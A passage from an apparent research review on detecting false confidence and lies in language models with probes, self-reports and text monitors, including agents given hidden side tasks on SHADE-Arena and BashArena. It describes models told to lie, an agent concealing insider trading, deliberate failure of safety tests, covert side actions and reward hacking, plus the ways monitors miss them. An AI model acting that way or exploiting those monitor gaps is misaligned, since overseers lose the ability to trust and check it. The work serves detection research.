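"Deception" is in quotation marks because Liu and colleagues don't claim that these models intended to deceive anyone. It was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, where the probe also made many confident mistakes. In most other disagreements, at least one of the two methods gave an uncertain answer.

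Better calibration on uncertain questions explained much of the probe's advantage. A probe that gives the right answer a 55% chance is scored as correct, but that result is poor evidence that the model was hiding the truth. The advantage also varied by dataset. With GPT-J, the probe was right 62.5% of the time and the model's answers 61.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The figures were 88.6% and 84.1% on the science questions in SciQ, and 71.0% and 50.4% on CREAK. A weighted average of the two methods' probabilities reached 90.5% on SciQ, so the answers contained some information that the probe had missed.

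The probe had learned from labelled examples, while the model had answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, the fine-tuned model's answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. The probe stayed ahead only on BoolQ, by 1.7 points.

### Stated and probed confidence in reasoning models

Current models can also state how confident they are. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this stated confidence with a probe in two models that reason in writing before they answer, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four sets of factual questions, ten times per question, and rated its confidence from 1 to 100 after each answer. The probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the last token before the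 answer, after the reasoning. The researchers trained it on answers to 10,000 other questions from TriviaQA, one of the four sets, and used it unchanged on the other three. A larger Qwen model marked the answers as right or wrong.

For Qwen3-14B, the results were:

| Question set | Answers right | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
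| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 |

The ECE of Qwen's stated confidence rises as accuracy falls, because Qwen kept stating high numbers on questions it mostly got wrong. The researchers also compared the two methods on the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The probe did better in all 24 comparisons, which covered two models (Qwen and Ministral), four question sets and three measures. Qwen gave no usable number for 28% of its NQ-open answers, but the probe's lead was about as large on questions where most answers had one.

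### Giving the stated number the same labels

The comparison in the table is unfair because the probe was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the stated numbers weren't adjusted using any such labels. Xi and colleagues therefore used the TriviaQA labels to correct the stated numbers too. Their main method, isotonic regression, keeps the numbers in the same order but replaces each with the share of right answers among training answers with similar numbers. On TriviaQA, this lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's. So on familiar questions, the labels alone could explain the probe's better calibration.

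On the other three sets, the corrected numbers had an average ECE of 0.274, about half the original 0.542, but the probe's average was only about 0.06. The correction fails because it changes a given stated confidence to the same number on every set. If answers with a stated confidence of 95 are right 90% of the time on TriviaQA but 50% of the time on a harder set, the correction turns 95 into 90 on both. A correction that preserves the order of the answers also can't improve the AUROC, so the probe still ranked answers better. A classifier that combined the stated number with visible clues (the length of the reasoning, the hesitations in it and the token probabilities) still reached an AUROC of only 0.858 on TriviaQA, compared with the probe's 0.948.

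Fine-tuning the model on the labels closed more of the gap. The researchers trained Qwen on its answers to the same 10,000 questions using ConfTuner, an existing method that teaches a model to state numbers with a low Brier score. On the three unfamiliar sets, the new numbers had an average AUROC of 0.815, about the same as the probe's, and an average ECE of 0.125, still roughly twice the probe's. Much of the probe's lead in ranking therefore seems to come from the labels, though this was a single training run.

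The probe can also be poorly calibrated. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probe trained on TriviaQA still ranked Qwen's answers much better than Qwen's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638. But the probe's ECE was 0.398, compared with 0.045 for the stated confidence. Qwen got 94% of these problems right, so the high confidence it usually states happened to match its accuracy.

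Comparing a probe with a stated confidence can also be misleading if the two come from different prompts. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, avoided this by reading the probe at the end of the prompt that asked for the confidence, which makes it a prompted probe. On average across five open models, the best probes still had a lower ECE than the confidence stated after the answer, by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics. Their AUROC was higher by 0.07 to 0.15. A difference in prompts therefore doesn't explain the gap, though here too only the probes were trained on labels.

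ECE can also hide a difference between the methods. In a study of Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, calibrated the stated confidence before comparing it with a probe and with the agreement among ten sampled answers. On the 842 questions for which they had all three, the results were:

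| Signal | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, calibrated | 0.033 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.147 |

Lower is better for both ECE and Brier score. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE because it stayed close to 28%, the overall share of right answers, but this also made it the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Agreement had the worst ECE but the best Brier score. It needs neither activations nor a stated number, but the model has to answer every question ten times.

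### Knowing the question or picking the answer

A confidence score can be high for two reasons. The model may usually get this question right, or this particular answer may be better than the others it could have given. An AUROC computed over all answers mixes the two. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, and a probe gives every answer to the same question the same score:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Probe's score |
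|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Question B | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

The 10 right and 10 wrong answers form 100 right-wrong pairs. In 81 pairs, a right answer to A outscores a wrong answer to B. In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question, so they tie and each pair counts as half. In the remaining pair, the right answer to B scores below the wrong answer to A. The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, and the ECE is zero because each score equals the share of right answers to that question. But the probe doesn't help find the one right answer to B. Its *within-question AUROC*, which compares only answers to the same question, is 0.5.

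The real probes were closer to this example than their overall scores suggest. Xi and colleagues calculated the within-question AUROC on about 1,000 questions per model that had both right and wrong answers:

| Model | Probe | How often the model gave the answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.637 | 0.669 | 0.544 |

The Qwen probe was also used to choose among 32 answers to each TriviaQA question. Its choice was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the most common answer. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of the questions, so the probe achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over choosing the most common answer.

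Some of what a probe detects about a question may be plain from the wording, as it may have been in Tillman and Mossing's SimpleQA test. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model answered, whether its ten answers would disagree. They compared the probes with a simple classifier that saw only which words the question contained. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the classifier did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe was useful, but probes at later layers did better.

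This distinction matters for the debate over *hidden factual knowledge*, facts that a model has stored but doesn't print. As Xi and colleagues describe it, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) argued that models have more factual knowledge internally than their outputs reveal, while *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio et al., 2025) found that internal states are only weakly able to pick the right response from a model's own samples. A high overall AUROC isn't enough to show hidden knowledge, because a probe can get one by detecting which questions the model can't answer. Showing that the model has stored an answer it failed to print requires comparing answers to the same question. The within-question scores above are better than chance, so the activations do contain some information about which answer is right. However, the frequency of each answer was about as informative,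 and anyone can measure that by sampling the model several times.

Probes can also detect a difference between right and wrong replies to the same question early in a model's reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) probed a model with 2.6 billion parameters on logic puzzles, using only the first 48 tokens of its reasoning and only replies that had not yet stated an answer. When two replies to the same puzzle would end in different answers, one right and one wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. The test used only 73 pairs. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which means that much of the information was in the text.

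Errors that a model makes consistently are harder to detect. Xi and colleagues retrained their probe for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and asked Qwen3-14B each test question with the options in four different orders. They then grouped the questions by whether Qwen's usual answer stayed the same:

| Qwen's usual answer | Answers right | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer in every order | 99% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
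| Changes with the order | 42% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Same wrong answer in every order | 4% | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Both methods gave higher scores to the consistent errors than to the answers that changed, even though the changing answers were right ten times as often. If a model has learned a falsehood as firmly as a fact, its activations may contain nothing that marks it as false. In that case, a probe can detect unstable answers but can't provide the fact the model lacks.

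### What stated confidence tracks

If stated confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, it may measure something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that it measures how ready the model is to stand by its answer. The main experiments used four models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of what would come next. Kumaran then showed the model its answer and let it either give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". For each confidence measure, the calculation was

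gap = AUROC for predicting the choice to commit − AUROC for predicting a right answer.

When models stated their confidence on a ten-step verbal scale, the gap was positive in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.13. The median gap was only about 0.02 for the probability the model gave its chosen option. This probability also predicted right answers better than the verbal scale did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65.

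A positive gap could arise even if stated confidence were an honest estimate of the chance of being right. Suppose a model commits whenever its confidence is at least 70%. Its confidence then predicts the choice perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the same confidence is a noisy estimate that predicts right answers with an AUROC of 0.65, the gap is 0.35. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that the option probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice to commit, but predicted right answers hardly better than chance. Stated confidence thus has a component that is related to the decision to commit but nearly unrelated to whether the answer is right.

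The pattern may not hold for smaller models. Ghosh and colleagues also asked their Qwen2.5 models to choose between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. A model that is 90% confident in its answer should choose to answer, because it should expect 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed in 26.8% of those. Across all cases, the correlation between stated confidence and the choice to answer was −0.07. Stated confidence also barely correlated with a rating on a five-step verbal scale, at 0.13. Nearly all the stated numbers were close to the maximum, so they couldn't predict much about whether a model would answer or whether it would be right.

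### How a model arrives at the number

A model asked for its confidence might compute it at that point, or it might have evaluated its answer earlier and retrieve the stored result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer and a final colon, after which the model printed its rating. A model's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so its activations at the line break could not reflect the instructions that followed.

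The researchers copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence example into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence example had much less effect, so the line break carried information specifically about confidence. Steering worked best at layers 21 to 25 for the line break and at layers 30 to 35 for the colon, which suggests that the information moved from the line break to the colon.

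They then blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Preventing the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%, and preventing the line break from attending to the answer at earlier layers changed about 20%. Each block left most ratings unchanged, so the information probably takes other routes too, but the main one seems to run from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

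A confidence rating can therefore draw on a state that existed before the question, unlike the mood ratings that Martorell and Bianchi studied. The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, while token probabilities explained only 10%, so this state isn't just a summary of how likely the answer's words were. Kumaran found that the state just after the answer also predicted whether Gemma models would later commit, and that it represented commitment and correctness along roughly perpendicular directions. The model does evaluate its answer, but this evaluation isn't purely an estimate of whether the answer is right.

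Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. They compared the two sets of weights, w and v, using

cosine = (w · v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer they tested. They concluded that the models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence.

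But perpendicular weights can still give similar scores. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, and they give an activation (x, y) the scores x + y and x − y. If x varies much more than y, both scores depend mostly on x. For example, if x and y are independent with variances of 9 and 1, the correlation between the scores is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. So the near-zero cosine alone doesn't show that stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

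The result also depended on how Miao and Ungar found the directions. When they used differences between class means instead of probe weights, the cosine reached 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 if it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. This suggests that asking for both together can harm the rating. Steering gave stronger evidence that the confidence direction matters. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along it changed the average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to as little as 18% or as much as 86%. Miao and Ungar then steered the stated number towards the accuracy probe's estimate, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

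### When the probe follows the answer

A probe trained to detect correct answers can also track the model's commitment to an answer, whether or not the answer is true. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on a model's first answers to TriviaQA questions and kept it unchanged while a user replied. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the user asked the model to answer again. When the model repeated a mistake, the probe's estimate that the answer was right rose by an average of 0.32, on questions that were not in its training data. Probes trained on shuffled labels never produced as large a rise. The probe's score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it.

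In another test, the user argued for a wrong answer. Tran compared how well four signals separated right answers from wrong ones before and after this:

| Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

*P(True)* is the probability that the model gives to "true" when it is asked whether its own answer is true or false. Like the self-report logit, it needs no labelled examples. It did as well as the probe before the user's argument and much better afterwards. When the user persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so the model was repeating the user's answer while giving it little chance of being true. Comparing the probe with the stated number alone would have missed how much the model's replies could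 reveal.

Tran tested P(True) in this way on a single set of questions. The probe's score on repeated mistakes rose on new questions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, but four other models showed small, mixed or negative changes. The result is therefore a reason for caution about using a probe in conversations unlike its training data, and doesn't establish a general rule about what probes measure.

### Training a model to state the probe's number

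Xi and colleagues used the probe to train the model's stated confidence, so that users who see only text could have access to the probe's estimates. They call this method *probe-guided self-distillation*. They sampled 20 answers to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions, scored every answer with the probe, and replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, both in the reasoning and after the answer. For example, Qwen answered York instead of Glasgow when asked for the first British city to be a European City of Culture, and stated a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so the researchers changed 85 to 66 and left the wrong answer in place.

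Another model then checked that the wording of the reasoning still suited the new number, so that "definitely" didn't appear beside a confidence of 35. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of each model, which hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, on 10,000 of the edited answers. The fine-tuned models then stated their confidence without a probe.

On the three question sets not used in training, Qwen's average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Ministral's ECE fell from 0.634 to 0.140. Fine-tuning Qwen on the same kind of answers with the original numbers left its ECE at 0.522, so the improvement came from the new numbers. Giving all answers to a question the same number, the average of the probe's scores, lowered the ECE further, to 0.099 for Qwen and 0.089 for Ministral. This fits the finding that the probe mostly detects which questions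 a model can answer.

Part of the original gap therefore came from how the models expressed their confidence, since they could learn to state much of what the probe had detected. Fine-tuning might instead have taught them something new about which questions are hard, because the probe's scores carry information from the correctness labels. Another result makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers also trained Qwen to state the share of its 20 answers that were right, which estimates its chance of success more accurately than the probe's score does. This gave an ECE of 0.227 on unfamiliar questions, twice as high as training on the probe's scores.

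Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on information already in the activations. Even on questions from the training set, the fine-tuned models reproduced the probe's scores (correlation 0.92) more closely than the measured accuracy (0.86). They also learned the probe's mistakes. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen gave the same wrong answer in all four orders, the version trained on the probe's scores still stated an average confidence of 69%.

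## Lies told under instruction and hidden actions by agents

Lies are easiest to study when researchers instruct a model to tell them. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, some with paired instructions to be honest or deceptive and others with replies to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on situations closer to real deception, including a trading agent that hid its insider trading, a model that deliberately failed safety tests and a chatbot that played a dishonest car salesman. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets.

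The recall figures held up less well, falling on the role-playing test set from 96% to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold. The released code had pooled token scores, which can make a threshold too loose because long replies contribute more tokens than short ones. Suppose a sample of ordinary chat has 98 replies of 100 tokens, in which every token scores 1, and two replies of five tokens. Every token scores 3 in one of the short replies and 4 in the other. A threshold of 1.5 flags only about 0.1% of the tokens (10 of 9,810) but 2% of the replies. Allowing only one false alarm in 100 replies requires a threshold above 3, which would miss a lie that scores 2.

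The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which needs no threshold. But a threshold set on ordinary chat may also flag too much honest text of other kinds. *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, a summary of the work, reports that the probe fired far less on chat unrelated to deception, and concludes that it may partly detect text *about* deception. If so, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies would flag more than 1% of honest replies about fraud.

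The same activations may still be useful to someone who already has a text monitor. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim compared a monitor that was given a probe's reading at each token with one that was not. The difference in performance measures only what the probe adds to the monitor, as did the gain that Li and colleagues measured for factual errors. Parrack and colleagues described the boosts from existing deception probes as "weak but encouraging".

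### Checking that the model knows the answer

Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test detectors on several kinds of lies that open models were prompted or trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues report that probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues performed near chance in many of its settings, as did the method of asking unrelated questions.

Some of the labels in Liars' Bench may be wrong. One setting uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. A model counts as lying if it answers correctly under several harmless phrasings but incorrectly when the question sounds harmful. Cooney and colleagues used a model without safety refusals to check the source questions. It flagged 20% as having the wrong answer marked as correct, 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having none. They then used a model to review the transcripts from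 Llama 3.3 70B, and its judgments contradicted 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels. If the labels were wrong in all these cases, even a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only (0.66 + 0.87) / 2 = 0.765. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the errors affected published results.

Cooney and colleagues built their own test set, *Varied Deception*, from TriviaQA, using Claude Opus 4.6 to remove questions with incorrect or non-unique answers. They kept a question for a given model only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt. The model then answered it twice more, once with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once with one that induced a lie through pressure, role-play or a direct instruction. The set has about 5,000 samples, drawn from 64 prompts of each kind. Half of the lie-inducing prompts also told the model to keep up the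 lie if challenged, which makes the test harder for any detector that asks a follow-up question. They acknowledge that some role-playing prompts may make a model sincerely adopt the false answer, so they use the set mainly to compare detectors.

They tested four detectors, which had different information and different labels:

| Detector | What it reads | Labelled training examples | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
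| Chain-of-thought monitor | The conversation and written reasoning, without the system prompt | None | 8 out of 10 |
| Reply probe | Activations averaged over the reply | True and false facts, with instructions to be honest or deceptive | Flags 1% of ordinary replies |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | Honest answers and lies about which country a city is in | Flags 1% of ordinary replies |
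| Unrelated questions | Logits for "yes" and "no" on 50 questions | At least 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 lies about science | Flags 1% of ordinary replies |

The monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, did not see the instruction to lie, whereas the other three detectors used signals from a model that had received it. But the monitor could read the reasoning, which may include an open statement that the model is about to lie. Cooney and colleagues did not ask the models to keep their lies out of their reasoning.

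The training data for the Did-You-Lie probe came from a model told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Cases in which an honest model falsely confessed were discarded. After that, "Yes" always followed a lie, but "No" could follow either a lie or an honest answer. The probe could therefore classify the "Yes" examples from the answer alone, but it needed other information to separate false denials from true ones.

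Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlations between balanced accuracy and an index of general capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. There were many exceptions, as the balanced accuracy on these models shows:

| Model | Chain-of-thought monitor | Reply probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions |
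|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The monitor was the best detector, or tied for best, on every model except Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models. Those four do not write separate reasoning before they answer, and the monitor scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on them. Without the reasoning, it could detect a wrong answer to a trivia question but had little way to distinguish a lie from a mistake. All four are among the least capable models on the list, so the monitor's higher scores on more capable models may come partly from having reasoning to read.

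Both probes did far better than the monitor on Llama 3.3 70B, where the monitor had little evidence to use. But asking that model unrelated questions worked as well as the reply probe, using only the model's answers. So the advantage over the monitor came from access to the model and the labelled examples, and didn't require reading activations.

Cooney and colleagues also repeated the unrelated-questions test using activations instead of the yes-or-no logits. The questions, the labelled lies and the rule for setting the threshold stayed the same, which makes this one of the fairest comparisons available. Median balanced accuracy was 0.81 with the logits and 0.76 with the activations, and the logits did better on 17 of 20 models. The activations contain at least as much information as the logits computed from them, but a classifier has to find the useful part among thousands of numbers per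 question. The researchers took activations from only one layer, and a different layer or classifier might have done better.

Other changes made little difference on average. Asking whether the last answer was honest or truthful, instead of whether it was a lie, lowered the follow-up probe's median from 0.82 to 0.79. Training the reply probe on the more varied instruction pairs of Natarajan and colleagues lowered its median from 0.84 to 0.81, though it helped on some models and hurt on others. Even after extensive tuning, the best single-layer detector on GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models tested, reached only 0.91. Both probes did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie.

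### What activations add when the labels are the same

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, gave classifiers progressively more access to a model while keeping the labelled examples the same. They used a part of Liars' Bench in which a system prompt tells the model to be truthful or deceptive, and the user asks whether a statement is true. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. They trained the classifiers, which were small neural networks, on transcripts from each of four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and tested them on statements not used in training.

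The first classifier saw only the text of the question and reply. The next also saw eight numbers summarising the probabilities of the reply's tokens. Later ones added activations from one layer at a time, starting near the output. The average AUROC depended on both access and the number of labelled transcripts:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
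| Activations from one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Activations from one layer therefore added about 0.19 when labels were scarce and 0.08 when they were plentiful. Across all settings, the first layer added 0.13 on average and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A network with 25 times as many weights gained at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

Full access also added 0.21 to the AUROC on Mistral, where text alone gave 0.78, but only 0.08 on Gemma, where text alone gave 0.91. With enough transcripts, the Mistral classifier could make up for not having activations.

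These figures probably overstate how much activations would add to a good text monitor. Goyal and colleagues' text classifier used token counts compressed into a shorter vector. It contains no facts about geography, so it can't detect the error when a model calls the statement "Oslo is in Norway" false. A language model reading the same transcript usually could. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the activations may also have carried traces of the instruction to deceive.

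The advantage was much less reliable on other kinds of lies. Classifiers trained on 3,000 transcripts with all the activations had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on new kinds. On the multiple-choice lies about dangerous knowledge, it fell to 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. On these lies, classifiers did best with the text and token probabilities, and adding activations lowered the AUROC slightly. For every classifier that used activations, more training transcripts also lowered performance on new kinds of lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average.

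The classifiers may have learned details specific to the instruction, which would explain why extra examples and activations made them worse. Wrong labels may account for some of the fall on the multiple-choice lies, since Cooney and colleagues questioned a third of the lies in that setting. But mislabelled test cases wouldn't explain why more training data made the classifiers worse.

### Monitoring an agent step by step

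An AI agent can take an action the user didn't request and say nothing false about it until many steps later. Hollinsworth and colleagues turned this into a lie-detection problem by adding a question after every step. On SHADE-Arena, the question was "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" An agent that answers "No" after taking such an action is lying, so the probes can use the contrast score.

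The researchers ran agents on 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios and 628 programming and system-administration tasks from BashArena. In some runs, the agent received only the user's task. In others, the system prompt also gave it a side task that the user hadn't requested. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged each step. Every step from the first side-task action onwards counted as positive, even if the agent had returned to the main task. Earlier steps and all steps in honest runs counted as negative.

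The probes learned from FIBS, the set of 163,016 transcripts described earlier, in which an estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong. For the text-monitor comparison, language models read each run up to the step in question and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The two kinds of detector did not have the same information:

| | Probes | Text monitors |
|---|---|---|
| The user's task and the agent's actions | Yes | Yes |
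| The system prompt with the side task | Yes, through the agent's activations | No |
| The agent's written reasoning | For Kimi K3, but removed for the other main agents | No |
| Labelled transcripts for training | 152,980 | None |

On BashArena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.980 and the best text monitor 0.976, an even smaller gap than on SHADE-Arena (0.987 and 0.977). Probes can therefore compete with monitors that see only an agent's actions, but these results don't show that probes beat the best monitors that also read its reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues left the reasoning out because future models may not reveal their intentions there. When agents do reveal them, a monitor that reads the reasoning could perform much better, as GPT-5.5 Pro did on Varied Deception.

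Access to the system prompt also matters, but it can't explain the whole result. Consider a probe that detected only the presence of a side task in the prompt. It would rank every positive step above every step from an honest run, but it would tie with the steps that an agent took before starting its side task. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, there were 11,021 honest steps and 5,875 of these earlier steps, so the AUROC would be

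(11,021 + 0.5 × 5,875) / 16,896 = 0.83.

A probe that detected only the prompt would have zero recall at a 1% false-positive rate, because it would give the positive steps and more than a third of the negatives the same score. The actual probes must therefore have detected something about what the agent had done, though what they detected could have depended on the prompt.

### Recall at different thresholds

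The differences in AUROC were small, but the differences in recall were often large. On a sample of BashArena steps by Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe caught 73% of the positive steps at a 1% false-positive rate, and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 35%, even though their AUROCs differed by only 0.004. On SHADE-Arena, the comparison depended on the agent and the threshold. The table gives the share of positive steps caught at three false-positive rates:

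| Agent | Detector | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Covariance probe | 73.0% | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | The agent's own model as text monitor | 30.2% | 53.0% | 70.9% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Linear probes | 45.6% | 63.7% | 78.9% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 as text monitor | 0% | 17.3% | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Covariance probe | 64.5% | 75.5% | 89.2% |
| Kimi K3 | GPT-6.1 Sol as text monitor | 65.1% | 75.1% | 92.0% |

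The probes had a clear advantage on Qwen. On Nemotron, they were ahead at the two stricter thresholds, but Haiku caught more at the 5% threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the probes outperformed every action-only monitor, but this is too strong for Kimi K3, where the best probe and the best monitor had almost equal recall.

Haiku caught nothing on Nemotron at a 1% false-positive limit because too many honest steps tied for the highest suspicion score, which was also assigned when Haiku refused to score a step. If 2% of honest steps share the top score, any threshold that flags a step must flag at least 2% of the honest ones. The same problem arises when a monitor often gives a score of 100. On BashArena, between 4.6% and 11.9% of the negative steps scored by GPT-6.1 Sol either got 100 or were blocked by the provider, so it couldn't be used at a 1% limit.

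This reflects a limitation of the monitors as tested and doesn't show that the transcripts lacked evidence. These monitors gave whole-number ratings, whereas a probe gives a continuous score. Averaging several ratings, or weighting each possible rating by its probability, might separate the tied steps. Without a finer score, the comparison at 1% partly measures how coarse the monitors' ratings were.

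Refusals made some results especially hard to interpret. With Qwen as the agent on SHADE-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of the positive steps and 5% of the negative ones. A refusal therefore suggested that the step was positive, but it came from Anthropic's safety filter rather than from the model's judgement of the transcript. Counting refusals as "not suspicious" instead gave an AUROC no better than chance.

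The wording of the question mattered too. On BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the question "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" for the probes, because the more general question caused false positives in long runs. For Qwen3.5-397B, the specific question raised each probe's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. The covariance probe led Haiku by only 0.004, so it would probably have fallen behind with the general question. On SHADE-Arena, they kept the general question even though the specific one usually worked slightly better, so they did not always choose the question that gave the best results.

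They also set every threshold using the negative steps from the test itself. This treats all the detectors equally, but anyone monitoring a new agent would have to carry the threshold over from other data, where false positives may be more or less common. Even a false positive rate of exactly 1% per step can be high for an agent, since honest runs on SHADE-Arena averaged about 31 steps with Qwen, which would mean roughly one false alarm for every three runs.

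### Asking the agent the same question

Comparing the probe with the agent's self-report removes most of these differences, because the self-report logit comes from the same model after the same run and the same follow-up question, and Hollinsworth and colleagues set its threshold in the same way. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught more of the positive steps than the self-report did for each of the three largest agents, on both SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The probe's main remaining advantage was its training on labelled falsehoods. Fitting a classifier to several of the agent's answers with the same labels would show how much of the gap this training explains.

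Self-report did much better in a simpler test, which asked about a single earlier answer rather than everything an agent had done over dozens of steps. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model consistently answered the same way, then gave it a hint pointing to a different answer. When the model followed the hint, they removed its reasoning and asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" The self-report logit and the axial probe both came close to a perfect AUROC on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. For these models, asking could be almost as informative as probing if the researcher used the logit and not just the printed answer. The probe was clearly better on the smallest Qwen model and on the two smaller Nemotron models.

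The agent probes improved as Hollinsworth and colleagues added training examples, with no clear sign of levelling off at about 153,000. The number of examples mattered more than the number of families they came from. With training sets of about 39,000 transcripts, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. The small effect of adding families is a little surprising, given how badly the probes of Goyal and colleagues transferred to new lies. But 14 families already cover far more variety than a single instruction to deceive, and the follow-up question puts lies from different settings into a similar form.

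Two 2026 studies, by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Bergen and colleagues, applied probes to reward hacking. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite them as signs of promise. Reward hacking can occur without a false statement, so someone may have to ask the model about its action before there is a falsehood for a lie detector to detect.

### A high AUROC with few catches

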